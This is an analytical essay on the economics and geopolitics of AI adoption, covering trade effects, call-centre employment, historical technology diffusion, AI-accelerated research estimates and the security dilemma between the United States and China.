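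In the WTO's projections, a low-income country that fails to catch up is like Home when Foreign gets better at making B. It falls behind but still becomes 8% richer. Catching up would add another 7 percentage points, which is a strong reason to adopt AI. But most of that missed gain is income the country could have created for itself, not income that richer countries took from it.

The IMF economists also expect AI to have a large effect on services that countries don't trade much, such as healthcare and education. A Danish hospital that uses AI well does not take patients from a Brazilian one. Such gains widen the income gap between countries without making the slower country poorer.

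A country with a national income of $1 trillion would lose $2.7 billion a year if foreign adoption of AI hurt it as much as trade with China hurt Honduras. It would gain about $14 billion a year if its own firms achieved the 1.4% productivity gain that executives expect over the next three years. On these figures, the gain from adoption (b) is about five times the loss from foreign adoption (L), and for most countries L may be zero or negative. The comparison could understate L, because AI may make it possible to trade many services that people now buy locally. The gain from adoption is also uncertain, since firms have so far reported much smaller gains than executives expect.

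### Where the profits go

A country can adopt AI quickly and still lose much of the benefit to foreign suppliers. Suppose its firms save $10 billion a year, before fees, by using foreign AI systems. If several suppliers compete, the firms might pay $2 billion and keep $8 billion. If one supplier dominates, it could charge $9 billion and leave them with $1 billion. The firms would still be better off than without AI, but the supplier's country would gain far more.

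A country can also lose profits it already has. Hsieh and Ossa explain that when a trading partner's productivity grows fastest in very profitable industries, those industries can expand there and shrink elsewhere. Their estimates suggest that China's growth did little harm in this way. AI could do more harm if foreign models replaced a country's own software companies, because the country would lose those companies' profits and the tax they paid.

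Faster adoption would not solve this problem, since every extra subscription sends more money to the foreign supplier. Competition between suppliers would help by lowering the price. A successful domestic developer might also help, which is partly why the European Commission wants public bodies to buy European AI, despite the delays this can cause.

### Call centres

Countries that export work AI can do have the most direct reason to worry. Samuelson illustrated a harmful foreign gain with call-centre work. School leavers in South Dakota used to answer calls about his credit card for one and a half times the minimum wage. His bank then moved the work to Bombay, where workers earned less than the South Dakotans but far more than their aunts and uncles had.

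AI may now take customer-service work from Bombay, as Bombay took it from South Dakota. A New York bank that answers its customers with a chatbot no longer needs to buy the service from India or the Philippines. Those countries are in the position of Home in the Ricardian example, which exports A to a customer that then learns to make A for itself.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the world's call centres employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the call-centre workers who move on take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

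The Philippines has not followed this pattern so far. Its contact-centre and outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the national industry association, cited in The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Employment can grow there while falling worldwide, because the association also counts outsourced work other than answering calls, and companies in rich countries may still be moving jobs to the Philippines to save on wages. If so, Philippine employment could keep growing until chatbots become cheaper and better than Philippine agents, and then fall quickly.

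Exporters can adopt AI too, but that might not protect their income. Suppose a country's call centres answer a billion calls a year for foreign companies at $5 each, and AI halves the cost of answering them. Competition between call centres could bring the price down to $2.50. The country would then earn less unless the number of calls at least doubled, and a bank's customers are unlikely to call twice as often because calls have become cheaper for the bank.

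Samuelson gave a more extreme case, in which China's productivity in its own export quadruples but customers want little more of it. The price falls so far that China's share of world income drops from a half to a fifth, and China ends up poorer than before its breakthrough.

A country that exports call-centre services may still need to adopt AI, because customers will leave if it keeps charging $5 when others charge $2.50. But adoption will not bring back the old price. The country's income from the agents it no longer needs in call centres depends on how quickly they can find other well-paid work, and Revelio's figures suggest that many have to accept a pay cut.

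## How long late adopters stayed behind in earlier technologies

A country that adopts a useful technology late usually misses some income. The competitive pressure argument depends on a stronger claim, that a late start leaves a lasting gap. Most of the evidence from about two centuries of earlier technologies suggests that starting a few years late mattered less than how widely and how well a country went on to use them.

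### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose a technology adds g to a country's growth each year, and another country, identical in every other way, starts using it D years later. Once both are using it, the late starter's income trails the leader's by

1 − 1/(1 + g)^D

If AI adds 1.5% a year, roughly what Goldman Sachs forecast for labour productivity, a country that starts five years late trails by about 7%. If AI adds 10% a year, the same delay leaves it about 38% behind. Electricity and computers never raised a whole economy's growth by close to 10 points a year, so the larger gap depends on AI doing something new, such as speeding up its own development.

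A late starter catches up if the technology stops adding to growth once everyone who can use it does, because the late starter is still gaining after the leader's gains have ended. A country that adopts on time but gains less each year than the leader falls further behind for as long as this continues. The table shows how far each country trails a leader that gains 1.5% a year.

| Years since the leader adopted | Five years late, growth continues | Five years late, growth stops after 20 years of use | On time, but gains only 0.75% a year |
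|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 13.8% |
| 25 | 7.2% | 0% | 16.9% |
| 50 | 7.2% | 0% | 31.0% |

The country that gains half as much is ahead of the late starters for ten years, then permanently behind them. The late starter that catches up in year 25 has still lost about 1.4 years' worth of income by then. That loss is a good reason to adopt promptly, but in the decision rule it is part of b, the gain a country would miss with or without rivals.

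### Arriving late and using less

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in these delays accounted for at least 25% of the differences in income per person between countries.

Records of when a technology first reached a country are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn, in a 2008 draft, inferred the date from how its use grew. Use tends to rise steeply soon after adoption and then flatten, so a steep curve suggests a recent start. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. They put Argentina's adoption at 1868, Japan's at 1901 and Nigeria's at 1959.

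To connect lags with income, the draft assumes that each extra year of delay makes a country about 2% poorer. A country ten years behind the United States in everything would therefore have an income about 18% lower. Comin and Hobijn compared such predictions with actual incomes in 123 countries, and the predicted gaps were about a quarter as large as the real ones. They suspect that lags explain more than a quarter, because data on old technologies in poor countries are scarce. But bad government may both delay adoption and make a country poor in other ways, so earlier adoption might not have closed even a quarter of the gap.

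Adoption lags have been shrinking for 200 years. In the draft, countries took 4.3 fewer years, on average, to adopt a technology invented ten years later than another. Most poor countries did not catch up as their lags shrank, which suggests that lags were not the main reason for their poverty.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, proposed that incomes diverged because poor countries fell further behind rich ones in intensity of use, or how widely they used a technology once it had arrived, even as their adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries. A 2017 version of the paper (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated adoption lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies in up to 139 countries. The intensity estimates are adjusted for income, so a low figure means that a country used less of a technology than its income alone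 would predict.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

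Spindles took more than a century to reach the average country, which then used them almost as much as Western countries did. The internet took six years, but the average country used it less than half as much as Western countries did. The decline in relative use was uneven, as the figures for cars show. Comin and Mestieri found that a continuous decline fitted the data better than a single drop around 1860.

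In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When the two economists put their estimates into a model of growth, differences in adoption lags and in how much countries used new technologies together produced about 75% of this widening. Lags explained half of the model's nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century, shorter lags helped poorer countries, but weaker use more than cancelled the benefit. If relative use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

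These results favour broad use over an early start for a government that must choose between them. A ministry that buys AI licences this year and leaves most of them idle is like the country in the last column of the first table. A ministry that takes five years to train its staff and then uses AI everywhere is level with the first ministry after ten years and about 8% ahead after twenty.

However, the study does not show how the ministry could achieve broad use. Intensity reflects anything that stops people using a technology, such as taxes, a lack of credit or, for cars, a lack of roads. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Starting early might help, since people learn by using a technology, but the study does not test this.

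### Factory electrification

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, to explain why measured productivity grew slowly while computers spread quickly. He made the argument in *Computer and Dynamo* and, more briefly, in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), which History News Network summarises. Electric light bulbs went on sale in about 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient. At that time, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

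A steam-powered factory typically had one huge engine, which drove machines on several floors through shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, they often kept the shafts. Under this "group drive" system, one motor turned a length of shaft that powered several machines. The factory saved some energy, but its machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor ("unit drive"). Owners could then build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. Walls could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafts, and one department could stop for changes while the others kept working. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that saving energy mattered less than producing more with the same workers and capital.

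*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity provided just over 50% of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year during the 1920s. Productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

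Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Many had steam plants that still worked well, and electricity from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. A factory that installed motors in 1900 but kept its old drive shafts could still lose to a rival that built a new plant in 1920. The same could happen to a company that buys AI subscriptions now but keeps its old procedures.

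Changes in the labor market contributed to the surge along with motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and trying to keep workers longer. This suited electrified factories, where one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production.

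Britain electrified later than the United States, but the gap in adoption closed within about ten years. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. British engineers could copy a developed system without repeating all the mistakes Americans had made while developing it.

British factories had electric motors, but they did not close the productivity gap with American factories. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright point to education as one likely reason. American employers could recruit large numbers of high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly, while in Britain apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. Adopting the motors earlier would not have given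 British factories such workers.

### How the United States overtook Britain

Britain had begun to lose its economic lead before its factories electrified. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most, whoever invented it. He rejects a common explanation that countries rise by dominating new industries, as Germany dominated chemicals in the late nineteenth century.

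*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of Ding's book, summarises his case. Germany had outstanding chemists, but the United States overtook Britain because machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts spread through American industry. Machine tools cut and shape metal, so a maker of sewing machines needs them as much as a maker of rifles does, while a lead in dyes does little for a sewing-machine factory.

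Ding attributes the difference mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. During the first industrial revolution, British workers learned mechanics at evening lectures. In the computer age, American universities taught programming to far more people than did original research. If he is right, a government that wants to benefit from AI should worry less about its best laboratory and more about whether ordinary manufacturers can hire people who know how to use AI.

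Ding's theory also has to explain why Japan led in new industries but did not overtake the United States. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding argues that computers spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, and that the United States then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

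David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan failed to catch up for simpler reasons, namely that it had too few people and was too comfortable to reform. He says its population was about a third of America's. Ding puts it at about half, which is more accurate, and adds that in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person 85%. Those figures show that the challenge was serious, but not that computers, rather than Japan's reluctance to reform, decided the outcome.

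Kang also argues that China, with four times as many people, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the United States as a great power. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a large population needs much of what it produces. He puts China's total output at about 65% of America's, or roughly a sixth as much per person. Both have a point, since China could match the United States in total output while using technology much less productively, but its people would still be far poorer.

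Other reviewers question whether anyone can use the theory in advance. Daniel Drezner objects that we recognise general-purpose technologies mainly in hindsight, and that their benefits take decades to arrive, longer than politicians plan for. Ding answers that researchers can identify some of them early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. He also says officials can at least avoid obvious mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers, but he leaves the rest to policymakers.

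Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the more damaging criticism that Ding does not specify which kinds of school or training system will work, so a system could be called good simply because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not specified them, and suggests that decentralised systems may adapt better. Until someone tests that suggestion on new cases, his theory is more useful as a warning against judging countries by their inventions than as a guide to which country will win.

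Even if Ding is right, his theory gives little support for rushing to adopt a technology. If a technology takes decades to transform an economy, a country has time to recover from a delay of two or three years, though not from decades of poor training. Losing first place also did not make Britain poor. Its manufacturing productivity grew about three times as fast between 1924 and 1937 as it had before the First World War.

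### Japan and other countries that caught up

In 1962 the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that economic backwardness has advantages. A late starter can import machines and methods that other countries paid to develop, and may grow very fast as it does. But it often lacks the banks, skilled workers or private investors that earlier industrialisers had, so the state or large banks may have to take their place.

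Japan is one of the best examples of a late adopter catching up. Comin and Hobijn report that in 1870, shortly after the Meiji restoration brought a reforming government to power, its income per person was 42% of the average for today's rich countries. It reached 56% in 1920, and by 1980 Japan was 26% above the average and about level with Britain. Over the same period, its delays in adopting new technologies went from among the longest in this group to among the shortest. David and Wright cite research showing that Japanese factories moved through the age of steam unusually quickly, and that from the mid-1920s they electrified at almost the same rate as American ones.

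South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore caught up later and faster. They had often been slower than countries in sub-Saharan Africa to adopt pre-1950 technologies, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries did. Their incomes grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995. Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from better technology and how much from heavy investment, so the shorter lags may not have caused most of it.

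Latin America, by contrast, lost its early lead. Argentina and Chile were among the richest countries in the world in the late nineteenth century, and the region adopted technologies from before 1950 sooner than the average country. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Argentina had steamships 33 years before Japan.

Some late adopters of earlier technologies caught up and others stayed behind, and we can't predict from the delay alone which will happen. People study Japan and South Korea because they caught up, so looking only at those two countries makes catching up seem easy. Sub-Saharan Africa adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country, and air freight 33 years later. For the newest technologies the extra delay has fallen to a year or two, but most countries in the region are still poor.

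### Qing China

China under the Qing dynasty is the usual example of a country badly harmed by adopting technology late. In the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, British steamships could sail up Chinese rivers against wind and current, while China had no steam warships. China lost, gave up Hong Kong, paid compensation and had to open five ports to British trade. The dynasty suffered further defeats and fell in 1912.

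Comparing Japan with China helps separate the effects of timing from those of institutions. The United States used steamships to force Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and Japan and China both began building modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s. In 1894 they went to war with each other. The Chinese fleet had two German-built battleships with heavier armour than any Japanese ship, but Japan won within a year and took Taiwan.

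By 1894 Japan and China had both been importing Western technology for about thirty years, so a later start cannot explain much of the difference between them. Japan had abolished its feudal domains, introduced a national land tax and made schooling compulsory within a few years of the Meiji restoration. The Qing court left much of its modernisation to provincial officials, who raised their own money and ran separate fleets. It chose its officials by examinations in the Confucian classics until 1905. When British merchants built a short railway near Shanghai in 1876, the authorities bought it and tore it up the following year. In 1894 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of railway, while China, a far larger country, had a few hundred.

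The comparison is imperfect because China was much larger and harder to govern, and the Taiping Rebellion, which killed perhaps 20 million people or more, had drained its finances. But these are also explanations, other than a late start, for why China stayed behind.

Timing better explains the first defeat. No reform could have given China a steam navy in the middle of the Opium War, and Britain used its lead while it had it. A temporary gap can do permanent harm if a rival is able and willing to exploit it by force. The delay formula omits this harm because it measures only income. For a country with no such enemy, the more useful lesson is that the Qing bought foreign technology for thirty years and gained little from it without the schools, taxes and railways to use it.

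### How fast AI is spreading

AI has reached most countries much faster than the technologies in the historical studies. Personal computers took an average of 14 years, but anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try a chatbot within months of its launch, unless the supplier or their government blocked it. Countries now differ mostly in how many people use AI and what they do with it.

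Microsoft reports that in the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people used AI in the richer countries it calls the Global North, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, a rate 57% as high. This looks like the pattern Comin and Mestieri found, in which a technology arrives early but people use it unequally, although Microsoft does not adjust for income.

The share of people who use AI is still more than twice as high in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it rose by about six percentage points in the Emirates and three in the United States, so the number of users grew by about a tenth in both. If the United States keeps adding three points a quarter, it will reach the Emirates' current level in a little over three years.

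Microsoft's measure counts even people who only ask a chatbot for an occasional recipe, and Gallup found that most Americans who use AI at work do not use it daily. Putting those three years into the delay formula and concluding that Americans are about 5% poorer for being behind would therefore be a mistake. Ding believes the United States is well placed to win what he calls the AI diffusion race, based on its engineers and its businesses' use of AI.

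History may also be a poor guide to AI. The technologies in the studies by Comin and his co-authors all turned out to be important, so the averages leave out losses from rushing into technologies that failed. David and Wright, discussing computers, warn that similar early figures don't mean a new technology will follow the same path as electricity. Businesses can adopt AI without waiting for a national grid, which should shorten the delays for both early and late starters.

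Late starters in AI could also lose access to the technology, a problem that buyers of steamships did not face. A Nigerian shipping company could keep using a ship after the builder stopped selling ships, but a company that rents AI over the internet loses it as soon as the supplier cuts it off. Wei and Solingen ask whether such dependence on foreign platforms could hold countries back. A government worried about this might reasonably keep a second supplier, or a model it can run on its own computers, even if it is in no hurry to adopt AI more widely.

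AI may differ from earlier technologies because it could replace workers quickly and help to spread itself. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers who install them, a country with few engineers might catch up much faster than Britain or Japan did. The same ability could also raise growth in the leading countries. If AI adds 1.5% a year, a two-year delay leaves a country about 3% behind, but if it adds 10% a year, the gap is about 17%.

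## When a lead grows by itself or becomes military power

The estimate that a two-year delay leaves a country about 3% behind includes only AI's effect on economic productivity. But AI may also speed up AI research, which would widen the leader's advantage, and governments can use it in war, where improving isn't enough if the enemy is still stronger. These are the best reasons to move quickly, and they apply much more to frontier development and armies than to ordinary businesses.

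### How a lead in months becomes a ratio

People usually describe a lead in AI in months. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of m months puts the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(m/T)

The usual proxy for capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* described a faster pace in early 2026 and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. But in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

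| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 |

At the faster pace, the follower still reaches the leader's present level six months later. But if a crisis breaks out before then, the follower faces an opponent whose models can do tasks 3.2 times as long as its own can, rather than 1.8 times. Faster progress therefore makes a short lead more valuable while it lasts. At this pace, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would mean models that can do tasks 10 to 100 times as long.

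These ratios compare task lengths, not power. Suppose one country's best model can do tasks that take a person ten hours, and another's can do tasks that take 32. Either model could probably write a two-hour program for an intelligence agency, and neither could be relied on to build a system that would take a person a year. The difference matters for tasks in between, and how much it matters depends on whether any of them would decide a conflict.

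Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few would matter more than any later improvement. A ratio of 1.8 could therefore hide a decisive difference, and a ratio of 10 could make no difference.

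Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Military plans are also hard to check, because a general may not learn whether a plan is any good until the fighting starts.

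### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

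The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

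Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained why. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of its algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

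pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. She also notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve times. Their reports only weakly support her estimate, because workers can overstate how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier survey showed.

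If better models keep making research faster, the gains could compound. Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, divides it into three links: better models do more research work, that work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) said that the first link was much stronger than he had thought. He said the second had also held up, since progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. He concluded that the loop "could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects fully automated research to make it two to three times faster.

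Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips, factories and electricity setting the limits. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against those limits arriving very soon. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how far ahead METR could forecast.

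### When the lead in time widens

Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead. In a hypothetical example, each level of capability is twice the one before, and better AI shortens every step. The leader needs four months to reach level 1, two more to reach level 2 and one more to reach level 3. The table shows when three possible followers, all starting six months behind, would reach the same levels.

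| Level | Leader | Follower with equal resources | Follower with fewer chips (steps take twice as long) | Follower that copies (steps take half as long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 10 | Month 14 | Month 8 |
| 2 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| 3 | Month 7 | Month 13 | Month 20 | Month 9.5 |
| Lead at level 3 | | 6 months | 13 months | 2.5 months |

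A follower that starts six months behind with equal resources stays exactly six months behind, because its own AI speeds up its research just as much when it reaches the same level. The lead widens only if the follower takes longer to pass through each level than the leader did, for example because it has fewer chips. METR's assessment covers one American company, so it does not show whether Chinese laboratories will get a smaller boost from models of the same quality.

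An equal follower still has reason to worry. In month 7, when the leader reaches level 3, the follower is a quarter of the way from level 0 to level 1, so the leader's models are almost seven times as capable. The follower will catch up by month 13 if research stops at level 3, but a hostile government in the lead might use its advantage before then. This is the strongest case for racing because it holds even if the lead never grows beyond six months.

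### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson had earlier asked whether a lead could grow across a whole economy. His essay, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), imagines a future in which AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. A larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one, following the equation

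Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years that have passed and k sets the speed. The table uses starting outputs of 200 and 100, with k at 0.0002, so the larger economy first grows by 4% a year and the smaller one by 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 333 | 125 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 167 | 6 |
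| 24 | 5,000 | 192 | 26 |

The smaller economy is always 25 years behind, but the ratio between their outputs keeps rising. The equation would give the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so it can only apply until some physical limit slows growth. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

Davidson considers four objections. The first is that countries that trade grow together, so the United States, with 25% of world output, could not outgrow a bloc of all other countries unless its share rose above half. He thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. America and its allies together already have more than half.

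No country is self-sufficient either. American chip designers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and breaking such ties would be expensive. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level if trade stopped suddenly. He thinks a leader might still accept the loss, because an economy that doubles every year would soon recover.

Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which is partly how Japan and China grew so fast. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their products abroad. Those companies would lose income, and Chinese competitors could take their customers. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. If American AI helped a German factory build better robots, the robots would be in Germany, where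 they could build more. The White House wants to export American AI as widely as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what Davidson's scenario requires.

One reader disagreed in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The reader argued that once AI systems have replaced human researchers, hardly anyone will know the secrets, so fewer people will be able to leak or steal them. That might protect research methods, but a customer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

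The last objection is that a bloc might fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a government could keep a single country from splitting. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A single company would find this even harder. If it owned $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and had nine months before a rival caught up, the machines would have to double every month to exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion of productive capital.

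### How rivals catch up

So far AI knowledge has spread easily. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. Even when a company keeps its model's weights private, competitors can train on the model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

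They also name stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines as technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. Both require expensive factories and skills that engineers learn on the job, so a rival gains little from reading a paper or querying the product. An American lead in chips is therefore likely to outlast a lead in models.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China fit this pattern. Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, said on a podcast in November 2025 that Chinese models were about six months behind the leading American ones, and that a year or two earlier he would have put the gap at one or two years (Chivvis and Kahl 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). He thought China was still several years behind in chips. He said Huawei's best chip was 60% to 70% as good as one Nvidia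 had released in 2022, and that about 75% of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or run by American companies, compared with 15% for China. An article for the Lowy Institute likewise describes China as behind in AI, "but not by years".

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month lead means handling tasks 3.2 times as long. But Kahl's estimate is a year old, and the comparison covers only models the public can use. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models they have not released. If American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap is wider than the public one. Chinese developers also cannot copy the answers of unreleased models.

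The gap in models shrank even though American companies had several times as much computing power, so copying and ingenuity can partly make up for a shortage of chips. This may work less well once AI does most of the research, because a lab with more chips could then run more automated researchers as well as more experiments.

### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Another country's productivity growth usually does little harm to a nation's income, but it can make the nation less safe. Political scientists call this a problem of relative gains. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed it as

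U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is a state's own gain from some arrangement, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose AI trade is worth 5 to one country and 8 to the other. With k at 0, the first country values the trade at 5. With k at 1 it values it at 2, and with k at 2 the trade is worth −1, so the country would refuse a deal that makes it richer.

The size of k depends on who the partner is and what it could do with its gain. The United States has little reason to mind if Canada gains more from AI, but more reason if China does. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, argued in 1991 that relative gains matter when a state could benefit from using them to attack, and matter much less when war would do it too much harm. Nuclear weapons should therefore lower k between great powers. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable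 China's nuclear forces, because many of those forces are not connected to networks. k also depends on how the partner uses AI. A Chinese system that coordinates thousands of drones could threaten American soldiers, but a Chinese hospital that uses AI to treat patients more cheaply does not.

States that arm to protect themselves can end up less safe. This is the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. If one country builds up its forces purely for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of that and may build up its own. Robert Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

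Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same model can find a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. The evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders is mixed. Kahl thinks drones and AI decision tools have mostly helped defenders in Ukraine by making it very hard for either army to take territory, and he favours similar weapons to deter a Chinese landing on Taiwan. Arbel and Tokson worry about an extreme case, in which a state that believes its rival is about to build an unstoppable weapon may decide to strike first. Being slightly ahead could then be more dangerous than being level.

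### What HMS *Dreadnought* did to the Royal Navy

How long a military lead lasts depends partly on what rivals need to copy it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that what they need most is money and the ability to reorganise. If an innovation is expensive but fits easily into an existing force, rich rivals soon buy it and the pioneer loses its advantage. If it requires new training, careers and ways of fighting, the advantage can last much longer. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, and few navies have ever operated a fleet of large ones.

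On Horowitz's theory, an army that only buys an AI system should expect its rivals to have something similar soon. Its advantage would last longer if it also reorganised its units and data around the system, but that is slow work. Large, successful forces may find reorganising hardest because they have the most habits and equipment to give up.

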